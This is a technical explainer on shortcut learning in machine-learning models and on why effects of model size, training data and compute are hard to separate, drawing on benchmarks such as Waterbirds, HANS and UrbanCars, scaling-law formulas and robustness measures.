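# Separating Model Size from Training Data in Studies of Shortcut Reliance

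## Shortcuts, and what grows when a model is scaled up

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets the right answer from the wrong part of its input. In the standard example, most photographs of gulls and ducks have water in the background, and most photographs of woodpeckers have trees. An image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones, can therefore score well by using the background, but it will often label a gull in a forest "landbird". Some studies find that larger models make this mistake less often, and others find that they make it more often. Larger models have usually also trained on more pictures or text, from more varied sources, with more computation, so it takes some care to find out whether model size or one of these other differences produced the result.

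Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a test called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The bird is the core feature, which defines the task. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but fails when its link with the label breaks.

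Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, put the same idea in terms of testing. A shortcut works on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures and fails on pictures from elsewhere, so a test from the same source cannot reveal it. There is no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. A compact candidate appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input into $z_{core}$ and $z_{spurious}$, and let $y$ be the target. Then

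$$z_{spurious} \not\perp y \mid z_{core} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{spurious} \perp y \mid z_{core} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and after training it carries none. Read strictly, this excludes Waterbirds, because the background adds nothing for anyone who knows exactly which bird is in the picture. But a half-trained network extracts only a rough version of the bird, and the background does add information to that.

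### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A group is a combination of label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. Suppose someone tests two classifiers on 1,000 photographs, with the groups in roughly the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set. One classifier uses only the background, and the other is an ordinary neural network.

| Group | Photographs | Background rule: correct | Network: correct |
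|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 730 (100%) | 728 (99.7%) |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 0 (0%) | 32 (80%) |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 220 (100%) | 207 (94.1%) |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 (0%) | 6 (60%) |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 973 (97.3%) |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. It is 0% for the background rule and 60% for the network. The background rule ignores the bird, yet its average accuracy is within 2.3 points of the network's.

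The network's counts for each group are invented, but its average and worst-group accuracy are what Sagawa and colleagues measured for a ResNet50, a common image network, after ordinary training. The ResNet50 had labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it still mislabelled 40% of new pictures of waterbirds on land. With only ten photographs in the rare group, one picture would change that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. The real test set therefore has as many of each kind of bird on land as on water, and the researchers weight each group by its share of the training set when they compute the average.

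### Where a shortcut gets in

Few models are now trained from scratch. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large general dataset, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs or text and pictures from the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round on a smaller dataset for a specific task, starting from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that pretraining produced.

Zero-shot use has no second round. The user describes the possible answers in words, and the pretrained model chooses among them. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes how this works in image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP. The model converts the picture, and captions such as "a photo of a pickup car", into lists of numbers, and returns the class whose caption has the numbers closest to the picture's.

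A network can learn a shortcut in either round of training. Zero-shot use changes no weights, so any shortcut a model shows there came from pretraining. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) laid a similar watermark over the test photographs, and zero-shot CLIP models got 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons. They tentatively attribute this to pretraining, since carton pictures in LAION, a public web collection used to train such models, also carry watermarks. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so 12 points is six photographs. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gained 40 points.

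The captions can also introduce a shortcut without any training. To sort cars into city and country types, Sarridis and colleagues used the words "sedan" and "pickup" in the captions. They avoided "urban" and "country" because those words could match the scenery as well as the car.

Whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut from pretraining depends on what the fine-tuning data contain. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which the dogs, but not the cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on pictures with no people in them. The presence of a person still swayed the final network strongly, even when fine-tuning could adjust every layer. Their explanation uses a linear classifier with weights $w$. Each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights in proportion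 to

$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ turns the classifier's score into a probability. The change always points along the example itself. If no fine-tuning example contains a person, no change ever touches the weight on "person", and the old habit survives.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report more hopeful results in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. Using one network size, they pretrained a network to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 images to recognise other attributes. For seven of eleven attributes, it was no more biased than a network with a neutral start. For the other four it was more biased, but more fine-tuning data could close the gap. About 4,096 images were enough for bags under the eyes, the most affected of the four. Shifting the correlation between gender and the attribute in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% also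 cut bias by almost half, with no loss of performance.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze most of the network's layers. Freezing cannot fully explain the difference, since the dog result held even when every layer could change. A more likely explanation is that the face data included men and women both with and without each attribute, whereas the dog-and-cat data contained no examples that contradicted the shortcut.

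### Five quantities under one word

"Scaling up" a model can mean increasing any of several quantities. Parameter count, N, is the number of trained weights. Unique data is the number of distinct training examples, and the number of passes (or epochs) is how many times training runs through them. Their product is data quantity, D, the number of examples processed, or of tokens (word fragments) for a language model. Data diversity is how much the examples vary in their sources, classes, contexts and combinations of label and shortcut. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, about 6 × N × D for a language model.

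Take a bird classifier with 25 million weights and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Weights | Different photographs | Passes | Variety | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 million | 5,000 | 100 | one region | 1× |
| Bigger network | 50 million | 5,000 | 100 | one region | about 2× |
| More photographs of the same kind | 25 million | 10,000 | 100 | one region | 2× |
| More passes | 25 million | 5,000 | 200 | one region | 2× |
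| More varied photographs | 25 million | 5,000 | 100 | ten regions | 1× |
| Larger images | 25 million | 5,000 | 100 | one region | about 4× |

Compute is hard to isolate because it changes with the number of weights, photographs and training passes. Varying it alone requires something like the change in the last row. Many image networks cut a picture into square patches, so doubling a picture's height and width gives the network four times as many patches to process. But the network also receives finer detail, so this does not isolate compute perfectly.

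Researchers have made changes of this kind on real data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) widened a small image network in steps from width 1 to width 96 while keeping the training photographs the same. One comparison in the 2019 Waterbirds experiments changed only the number of passes through the training photographs. The ResNet50's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% after 300 passes and 6.7% after one. Its average accuracy differed much less, at 97.3% and 93.8%. Network size and training set can't explain the 53-point gap in worst-group accuracy, because both were the same.

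Adding data does not necessarily make a dataset more varied. If a collector gathers ten times as many bird photographs in the same way, 95% of the waterbirds will still be on water. The background will predict the label as well as before, although the network will have about 560 exceptions to learn from instead of 56. A more varied dataset would have a larger share of exceptions, such as gulls in forests. Geirhos and colleagues judged in 2020 that shortcut opportunities "are by no means disappearing" as datasets grow by orders of magnitude, since large collections reproduce the regularities of the places they come from.

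### The tests

Waterbirds is small, with 4,795 training pictures. In the same 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues set up two further tests, using groups that already occurred in existing data. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond (blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures). MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which often goes with contradiction in the training data. The three labels, with and without negation, make six groups.

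HANS tests a different shortcut, word overlap, in the same language task. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) built its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates so that relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", though both sentences use the same words. Models are trained on MultiNLI, where 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, and are then tested on HANS. The paper's four models mostly scored under 10% on the misleading pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

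UrbanCars, from Li and colleagues, has two shortcuts. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with a second object beside it such as a fireplug or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object form eight groups. Background and object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so neither matches in 0.25% of the training pictures. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training pictures per class, which makes ten such pictures for each kind of car. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects these pictures, so Li and colleagues also report the drop in accuracy for each shortcut separately. The pictures consist of layers, so a researcher can replace the background without changing the car or the object, as in *Inference Dynamics* (2026).

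### Was it the parameters?

When a larger model relies less on a shortcut, it can be hard to tell whether the extra parameters caused the improvement, as the watermark results of Li and colleagues show. Their watermark cut a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 26.7 points. A much larger network trained on the same ImageNet pictures lost 14.1 points, and a network of the same larger design lost 6.5 when it was first pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Each change roughly halved the loss. The first improvement looks like an effect of size and the second like an effect of data, but the larger network also had a different architecture, and the Instagram pretraining used a different training method.

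McCoy and colleagues asked a related question about failures on HANS: whether they came from the model's architecture or its training set. A model that received the grammatical structure of each sentence did better on some of the misleading pairs than two others trained on identical data, so architecture had some effect. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set also reduced the failures, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training data caused much of the problem. These experiments did not isolate the effect of the number of weights.

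Someone with a fixed budget needs to know whether extra parameters or better training data reduced shortcut reliance. A larger model costs more to train and more to run on every query, while better data cost money to collect and sort but don't add to the running cost. If the extra parameters caused the improvement, the larger model might be worth its price. If larger models merely tended to be trained on better data, a smaller model trained on that data could do as well, and a larger one trained on the old data might do no better than its predecessor.

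Published advice on model size conflicts. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) recommend larger pretrained models when the groups in the data are unknown, because extra size helped or did no harm in their fine-tuning experiments. Sarridis and colleagues ranked 194 published image-text models and found almost no link between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with training dataset size was 0.41. They also report an average of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on one carefully filtered dataset, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. They credit the filtering alone, which is probably too strong because the two averages cover different sets of networks. The first study fine-tuned its models and the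 second used them zero-shot, so each study's advice could be right for the models it tested.

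## Why size, data and compute are hard to separate

A regression across many trained language models cannot separately estimate how size, data and compute affect shortcut reliance. A regression estimates how much a score changes with one quantity while the others stay fixed. But a language model's compute is almost exactly its parameter count times the amount of training data times a constant, so fixing any two of these quantities nearly fixes the third.

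Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed where the constant comes from. A transformer, the standard network design for language models, uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token costs about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which costs about 4N more. A run that processes D tokens therefore costs

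$$C \approx 6ND, \qquad \log C = \log 6 + \log N + \log D.$$

Now suppose worst-group accuracy S depends on all three quantities:

$$S = a + b_N \log N + b_D \log D + b_C \log C.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$S = (a + b_C \log 6) + (b_N + b_C)\log N + (b_D + b_C)\log D.$$

The models' scores determine the sums in brackets but not the separate effects. If $b_C$ rises by 4 points, $b_N$ and $b_D$ each fall by 4, and the constant $a$ adjusts, every prediction stays the same. Adding more models doesn't help, because the same equation holds for them. A researcher can leave compute out of the regression, but then the estimated effects of size and data each include compute's effect.

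The approximation is close. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. These small differences come from the shape of each network, so a regression that used them to estimate the effect of compute would mix it with the effect of architecture.

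Compute can vary more freely if the number of operations per token changes. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, replace the 6 with a constant that depends on the architecture. A researcher can then vary compute while holding size and data fixed by comparing architectures with different constants, but the architecture changes too. For example, in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) fed the network's final internal state for each token into its input for the next one, which raised training compute per token by 20 to 27% at the same model size. In their fitted formula, the modified network behaved like an ordinary transformer with 10 to 19% more parameters. Whether that is an effect of compute or of architecture is partly a matter of definition.

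Even N can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its compute depends on the number of active parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) therefore argues for counting both total and active parameters.

### Repeated passes add a fourth quantity

With D written as unique tokens U times passes R, the equation becomes

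$$\log C = \log 6 + \log N + \log U + \log R.$$

There are now four quantities, of which three can vary independently. A model trained for one pass over 200 billion unique tokens has the same N, D and C as a model of the same size trained for four passes over 50 billion unique tokens. A table that lists only those three numbers would not distinguish the two runs.

A repeated token is usually worth less than a new one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe a formula from Muennighoff and colleagues that converts repeats into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

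$$D_{\text{effective}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right)\right].$$

The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value for training. Huang and colleagues estimate it at 14.6 for models with 100 unique tokens per parameter, so four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text.

The cost of repetition also depends on model size. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and found that larger ones overfit sooner: they did worse on new text as they kept training on the same old text. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty proportional to

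$$(R - 1) \times \frac{N}{U}.$$

Huang and colleagues saw no overfitting through four passes, even at 778 million parameters. This is compatible with Lovelace and colleagues' result, because Huang and colleagues gave every model at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, so the number of parameters per unique token (N/U) never exceeded 0.08. One of Lovelace and colleagues' models had 700 million parameters and 250 million unique tokens, so its N/U was 2.8, which is 35 times that maximum.

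The image experiments on shortcuts go much further in this direction. On Waterbirds, the ResNet50 had about 5,000 weights per training image and made 300 passes over the data. An image carries more information than a token, so weights per image and weights per token aren't directly comparable. Still, comparing model sizes on such data also compares how networks of different sizes respond to heavy repetition.

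### Three models and a fourth

Here is an invented example with one pass over the data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 60% |
| Medium | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 70% |
| Large | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 80% |

At each step, parameters and tokens both grow tenfold and accuracy rises by 10 points. Any division of the 10 points between size and data fits all three models perfectly. Size could account for all 10, or data could, or they could contribute 5 each. Size could even contribute 15 while extra data takes away 5. Crediting compute instead, with 5 points for every tenfold increase in operations, fits just as well.

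A fourth model, with 10 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, separates these explanations. It differs from Medium only in the number of training tokens (and the compute needed to process them), and from Large only in the number of parameters.

| Points per tenfold parameters | Points per tenfold tokens | Predicted accuracy of the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 | 65% |
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
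| 5 | 5 | 75% |
| 0 | 10 | 80% |

A score of 80% points to data and 70% points to size. The table is based on the assumption that the two effects add up, which may be false. A score of 80% shows only that ten times the tokens added 10 points at 10 billion parameters, and that ten times the parameters added nothing at 2 trillion tokens. Extra parameters might still help when there is less text. Checking that would take a fifth model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. If it also scored 80%, either change alone would have been enough. Kaplan and colleagues found this kind of dependence in ordinary language modelling, where performance improved steadily with size, data or compute only as long as the other two weren't limiting it.

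In real collections of models, log N and log D are rarely perfectly correlated, but a near-perfect correlation is almost as bad. When two causes have correlation r, the standard error of each estimated effect is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 between log N and log D, this factor is about seven, so a researcher would need about fifty times as many models to get the same precision.

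### Compute-optimal training

The example's 20 tokens per parameter come from a recipe that many developers adopted after 2022. Until then, most large language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size, including GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion. This practice followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most extra compute on a larger model.

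Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens to get the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, so larger models trained on fewer tokens. At every budget, the loss fell and then rose as size increased, so each budget had a best size. The best size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of compute. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters on about 205 billion.

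They also fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first number is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the cost of too small a model, and the third is the cost of too little data. Write the last two terms as $A/N^\alpha$ and $B/D^\beta$. With the product ND fixed by the budget, the loss is lowest where a small shift from tokens to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses:

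$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha} = \frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log D = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log N + \text{constant}.$$

This is a straight line, and a developer who follows the recipe at several budgets will produce models that lie along it. A regression on those models can't separate the effect of log N from that of log D. The fitted exponents give a slope of about 1.2, and Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods give about 1. With a slope of 1 and 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120N², so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute.

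They tested the recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Later developers trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small model is cheaper to run, so training one for much longer than the recipe recommends can be worthwhile. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion (about 890 per parameter). Huang and colleagues collected the figures for 257 published base models. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those from 10 to 100 billion.

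Judging by these medians, the link between size and data seems to have weakened. If models of 0.5, 5 and 50 billion parameters represent the three bands, they would have been trained on about 3.4, 5.2 and 10.5 trillion tokens, so parameters grow a hundredfold while tokens grow only threefold. Among such models, size varies mostly with compute. The same was true before 2022, when many model families used the same number of training examples at every size (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*).

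Models that depart from the line often differ in the kind of data too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two other web collections. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, mentions work in which better data lowered the best ratio. Developers may therefore choose different ratios because their text differs in quality, and a regression could attribute the effect of quality to model size or data quantity.

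### Four questions about the effect of size

Even with perfect records, "the effect of size" can mean several things. A researcher might compare a small and a large model trained on the same data for the same number of passes. A developer with a fixed budget would compare them at equal compute, so the larger one would get less data. Readers of published results often compare models that were each trained on roughly the best amount of data for their size. A theorist might ask what would happen if data were unlimited.

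The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. The table compares a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion. Lower loss is better.

| Question | Tokens, 1 billion parameters | Tokens, 10 billion parameters | Loss, 1 billion | Loss, 10 billion | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and passes | 200 billion | 200 billion | 2.33 | 2.13 | larger |
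| Same compute | 200 billion | 20 billion | 2.33 | 2.39 | smaller |
| Best data budget for each | 20 billion | 200 billion | 2.58 | 2.13 | larger |
| Unlimited data | unlimited | unlimited | 2.04 | 1.85 | larger |

The larger model's advantage is more than twice as big when each model gets its best data budget as when both train on the same data, because the first comparison also includes the effect of training on ten times as much text. At equal compute, the advantage disappears.

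The effect of size on worst-group accuracy can change sign in the same way. Suppose that in the earlier example a tenfold increase in parameters adds 3 points and a tenfold increase in tokens adds 7. The larger model then scores 3 points higher on the same data, 10 points higher when data grow in proportion to size, and 4 points lower at equal compute. Three researchers could therefore correctly report three different effects of size on shortcut reliance.

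Gopher and Chinchilla can be compared at equal compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested both on Winogender sentences, which test whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to. In some of these sentences, the right answer goes against the gender stereotype of an occupation, so using the stereotype as a shortcut gives the wrong answer. On those sentences, Chinchilla got 76.7% right and Gopher 66.7% with female pronouns. With male pronouns, the scores were 62.5% and 59.2%.

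So Gopher, with four times Chinchilla's parameters, did worse. This doesn't show that extra parameters strengthened the stereotype, because Gopher was also trained on less than a quarter of the tokens, with an older optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and a slightly different mix of text. Gopher also did worse on sentences that fit the stereotype. With male pronouns, the gap between the two kinds of sentence was 17.5 points for both models, so Chinchilla was more accurate but no less reliant on the stereotype. With female pronouns, the gap was 9.1 points for Gopher and 5.8 for Chinchilla.

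Comparing models of different sizes on the same data is the cleanest test of parameter count. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this comparison possible with *Pythia*, a family of eight model sizes trained on the same text in the same order. But the result depends on how much data there is. Bryant and Liu trained networks of many sizes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With all 60,000 training images, the lowest loss came at around 250,000 weights, and larger networks did worse. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which they fitted to runs of less than one pass over the data, cannot produce this result because it always gives a larger model a lower loss on the same data.

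Unlimited data can also reverse a published ranking. In the table, the smaller model would reach a loss of 2.04 with unlimited text, better than the larger model's 2.13 from 200 billion tokens. By the formula, the smaller model would need about 12 trillion tokens to match the larger model's loss, far outside the range of the experiments. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps like this one, which more data can close, from gaps that would remain however much text the smaller model got.

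### Diversity is not a single number

The equations above treat all tokens as alike, but shortcut reliance depends heavily on which examples the data contain, and no single number describes that. Suppose one collection of bird photographs comes from ten regions and has 95% of its waterbirds on water, while another comes from one region and has half of them on water. A network trained on the second has less reason to use the background, because the second has more varied combinations of bird and background. Yet a count of regions would rank the first collection higher. If the shortcut were a regional style of photography, the first would be the better one to train on.

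Text has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two collections with equal token counts can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty, contamination and relevance to the task. A researcher could record all of these, but would then have to estimate many more effects from the same few models.

Diversity also tends to change when a collection grows, since the best sources run out first. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplied 1% of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, which took 3.4 passes over the whole encyclopedia, while code from GitHub supplied 4% with only 0.13 of a pass. Gopher had trained on the same sources in different proportions, with Wikipedia at 2%. Keeping that share for Chinchilla would have taken nearly seven passes.

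To increase the training text tenfold again, a developer must either repeat Wikipedia about 34 times or let its share fall to about a tenth of a percent. The extra repetition or the changed mix could alter how often a shortcut holds in that text, for instance if encyclopedia articles and web forums describe nurses and engineers differently.

Researchers can vary quantity alone within a fixed collection of data. For their latent-feedback experiments, Huang and colleagues removed duplicates from a large text sample and ordered the documents so that any opening portion had the same proportions of sources and topics as the whole. Each smaller dataset was the opening portion of the larger ones. This keeps the recorded mix of sources and topics constant, but a larger dataset will still contain more rare combinations, such as a female engineer in a legal document.

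## Measuring shortcut reliance across unlike models

Even when two models differ only in size, the choice of how to score them can create or remove a size effect. Suppose a small classifier has an average accuracy of 80% and a worst-group accuracy of 50%, and a larger one trained on the same pictures has 90% and 60%.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Verdict on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
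| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 60% | better |
| Gap between average and worst group, in points | 30 | 30 | unchanged |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.79 | worse |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an accuracy of $p$. On average, the small model gets four answers right for each wrong one and the large model gets nine, a log-odds gain of ln(9/4) = 0.81. In the worst group, the small model gets one answer right for each wrong one and the large model gets one and a half, a gain of 0.41. The large model makes half as many mistakes as the small one on average, but only a fifth fewer in the worst group.

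Log-odds account for the 100% ceiling on accuracy. A model at 95% cannot gain ten points, so a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever the model relies on. But someone who photographs gulls in forests will get more correct labels from the larger model, even if its log-odds gap has widened. Worst-group accuracy is the better measure for that person, while a gap is closer to what a researcher wants to know about the model's use of the background.

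A gap can also be small because the model is poor, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues tested a method that balances the groups by discarding training pictures, which leaves only about 80. Its accuracy was 71.1% on pictures with the groups in the same proportions as in training, and 6.3 points lower when background and object both conflicted with the car. Their own method, which uses pictures with swapped backgrounds and objects, had an accuracy of 96.7% and a drop of 5.9 points. The gaps are almost the same, but the second model is about 26 points more accurate.

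The measured effect of model size can also depend on which shortcut a researcher tests. Li and colleagues tested several shortcuts on the base and large versions of a vision transformer, both trained only on ImageNet.

| Measure (lower is better) | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when a watermark covers the picture | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Accuracy lost when the textures change | 62.6 | 61.4 |
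| Accuracy lost on paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 50.4 | 53.2 |
| Accuracy lost when the background comes from another class | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Accuracy gained on cartons from the watermark | 26 | 34 |

The large network did better on two measures and worse on three. Most of the differences are small, and the eight-point difference on cartons amounts to only four pictures. The large network was also slightly less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (79.7% against 81.1%), so its training may not have suited its size.

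### Effective robustness

Larger models are usually more accurate on ordinary tests, and models that do better on ordinary tests usually do better on shifted ones. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed measuring effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on ordinary tests predicts.

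To compute it, a researcher first picks a reference set of models and tests each one on ordinary and on shifted data. Plotted in log-odds, the two accuracies tend to fall near a straight line. The researcher fits that line,

$$\text{logit}(\hat{y}) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b,$$

where $x$ is ordinary accuracy, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted shifted accuracy and logit is the log-odds function. A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus $\hat{y}$.

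The same calculation applies to the two classifiers above, with worst-group accuracy as the shifted score. Suppose the small model lies exactly on the line. If the slope $w$ is 1, the larger model's average accuracy predicts a worst-group accuracy of 69%, so its actual 60% gives an effective robustness of −9 points. If the slope is 0.5, the prediction is exactly 60% and its effective robustness is zero. The gap in log-odds always corresponds to a slope of 1, while effective robustness uses the slope from the reference models and so depends on which models are chosen.

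Taori and colleagues fitted a line relating models' standard accuracy to their accuracy under shift. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, they found that the main ones above the line had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set, but some models with extra data did not rise above it. Miller and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of models on many kinds of shift and named the linear relationship "accuracy on the line".

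If models move up along the line as they get larger, their effective robustness is zero at every size, even though they make fewer mistakes on shifted pictures. One study could then correctly report that size improves shifted accuracy, and another that it does not change effective robustness.

The reference line can also hide a difference in training data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the shifted test came from cameras absent from training. A network could identify animals partly from the fixed scenery around a camera, a shortcut that would fail at a new site. Reproducing a result of Miller and colleagues, they found that networks pretrained on ImageNet lay on one line and networks trained from scratch on a lower one. If the large models in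 a collection were pretrained and the small ones were not, a line fitted to the small models would make size look like a source of robustness.

Accuracy on shifted data does not track ordinary accuracy for some kinds of image corruption, and it occasionally falls as ordinary accuracy rises. In such cases, a model's distance from a fitted line has no clear meaning.

### Models trained on different collections

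Effective robustness assumes that the ordinary test resembles the training data of every model being compared. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines a case where this assumption fails. It compares networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet.

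The YFCC networks appeared more robust than the ImageNet networks when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but less robust when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. A network usually scores lower on an ordinary test that doesn't resemble its training pictures. Its predicted score on the shifted test is based on that ordinary score, so the prediction is also low and the network scores above it.

Their remedy is to use one ordinary test for each training collection and fit a plane instead of a line:

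$$\text{logit}(\hat{y}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + b.$$

Here $x_1$ might be accuracy on ImageNet and $x_2$ accuracy on the YFCC test. Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two scores, so Shi and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They did the same for ImageNet and LAION.

LAION networks had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only ordinary test, but 0.0 when there were two. For YFCC networks, it fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points. On ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the plane also reduced the average error in predicting shifted accuracy from 9.2 points to 1.3.

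These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the plane was fitted partly to the same networks, and fitting pulls their average distance from it towards zero. Shi and colleagues also downloaded a set of LAION models and left them out of the fit, which makes them a better check. The average effective robustness of these models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although they still beat the prediction by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

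The training data may have made a difference even when the result is near zero. A model's score on a LAION test partly reflects whether it trained on LAION, so holding that score fixed can remove a real benefit of LAION pictures along with the artefact. The method shows that ordinary accuracy on both collections predicts shifted accuracy well, but it doesn't show why a model is accurate on either.

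The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. A test on sketches may be only a small shift for a model that saw many sketches during pretraining. Shi and colleagues do not intend the new measure to replace the old one for models trained on a single dataset, and the two can rank the same models differently. A study that varies model size on one dataset can therefore use a single ordinary test.

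### Changing or ranking the shortcut

Some measures don't need a reference line. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports flip rates on UrbanCars, the share of answers that change when a researcher swaps only the background or only the second object. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had flip rates of 22.9% for backgrounds and 18.0% for objects. A flip rate measures the shortcut's influence directly and doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right. Its weakness, which the gap shares, is that a model that gives every picture the same label scores zero.

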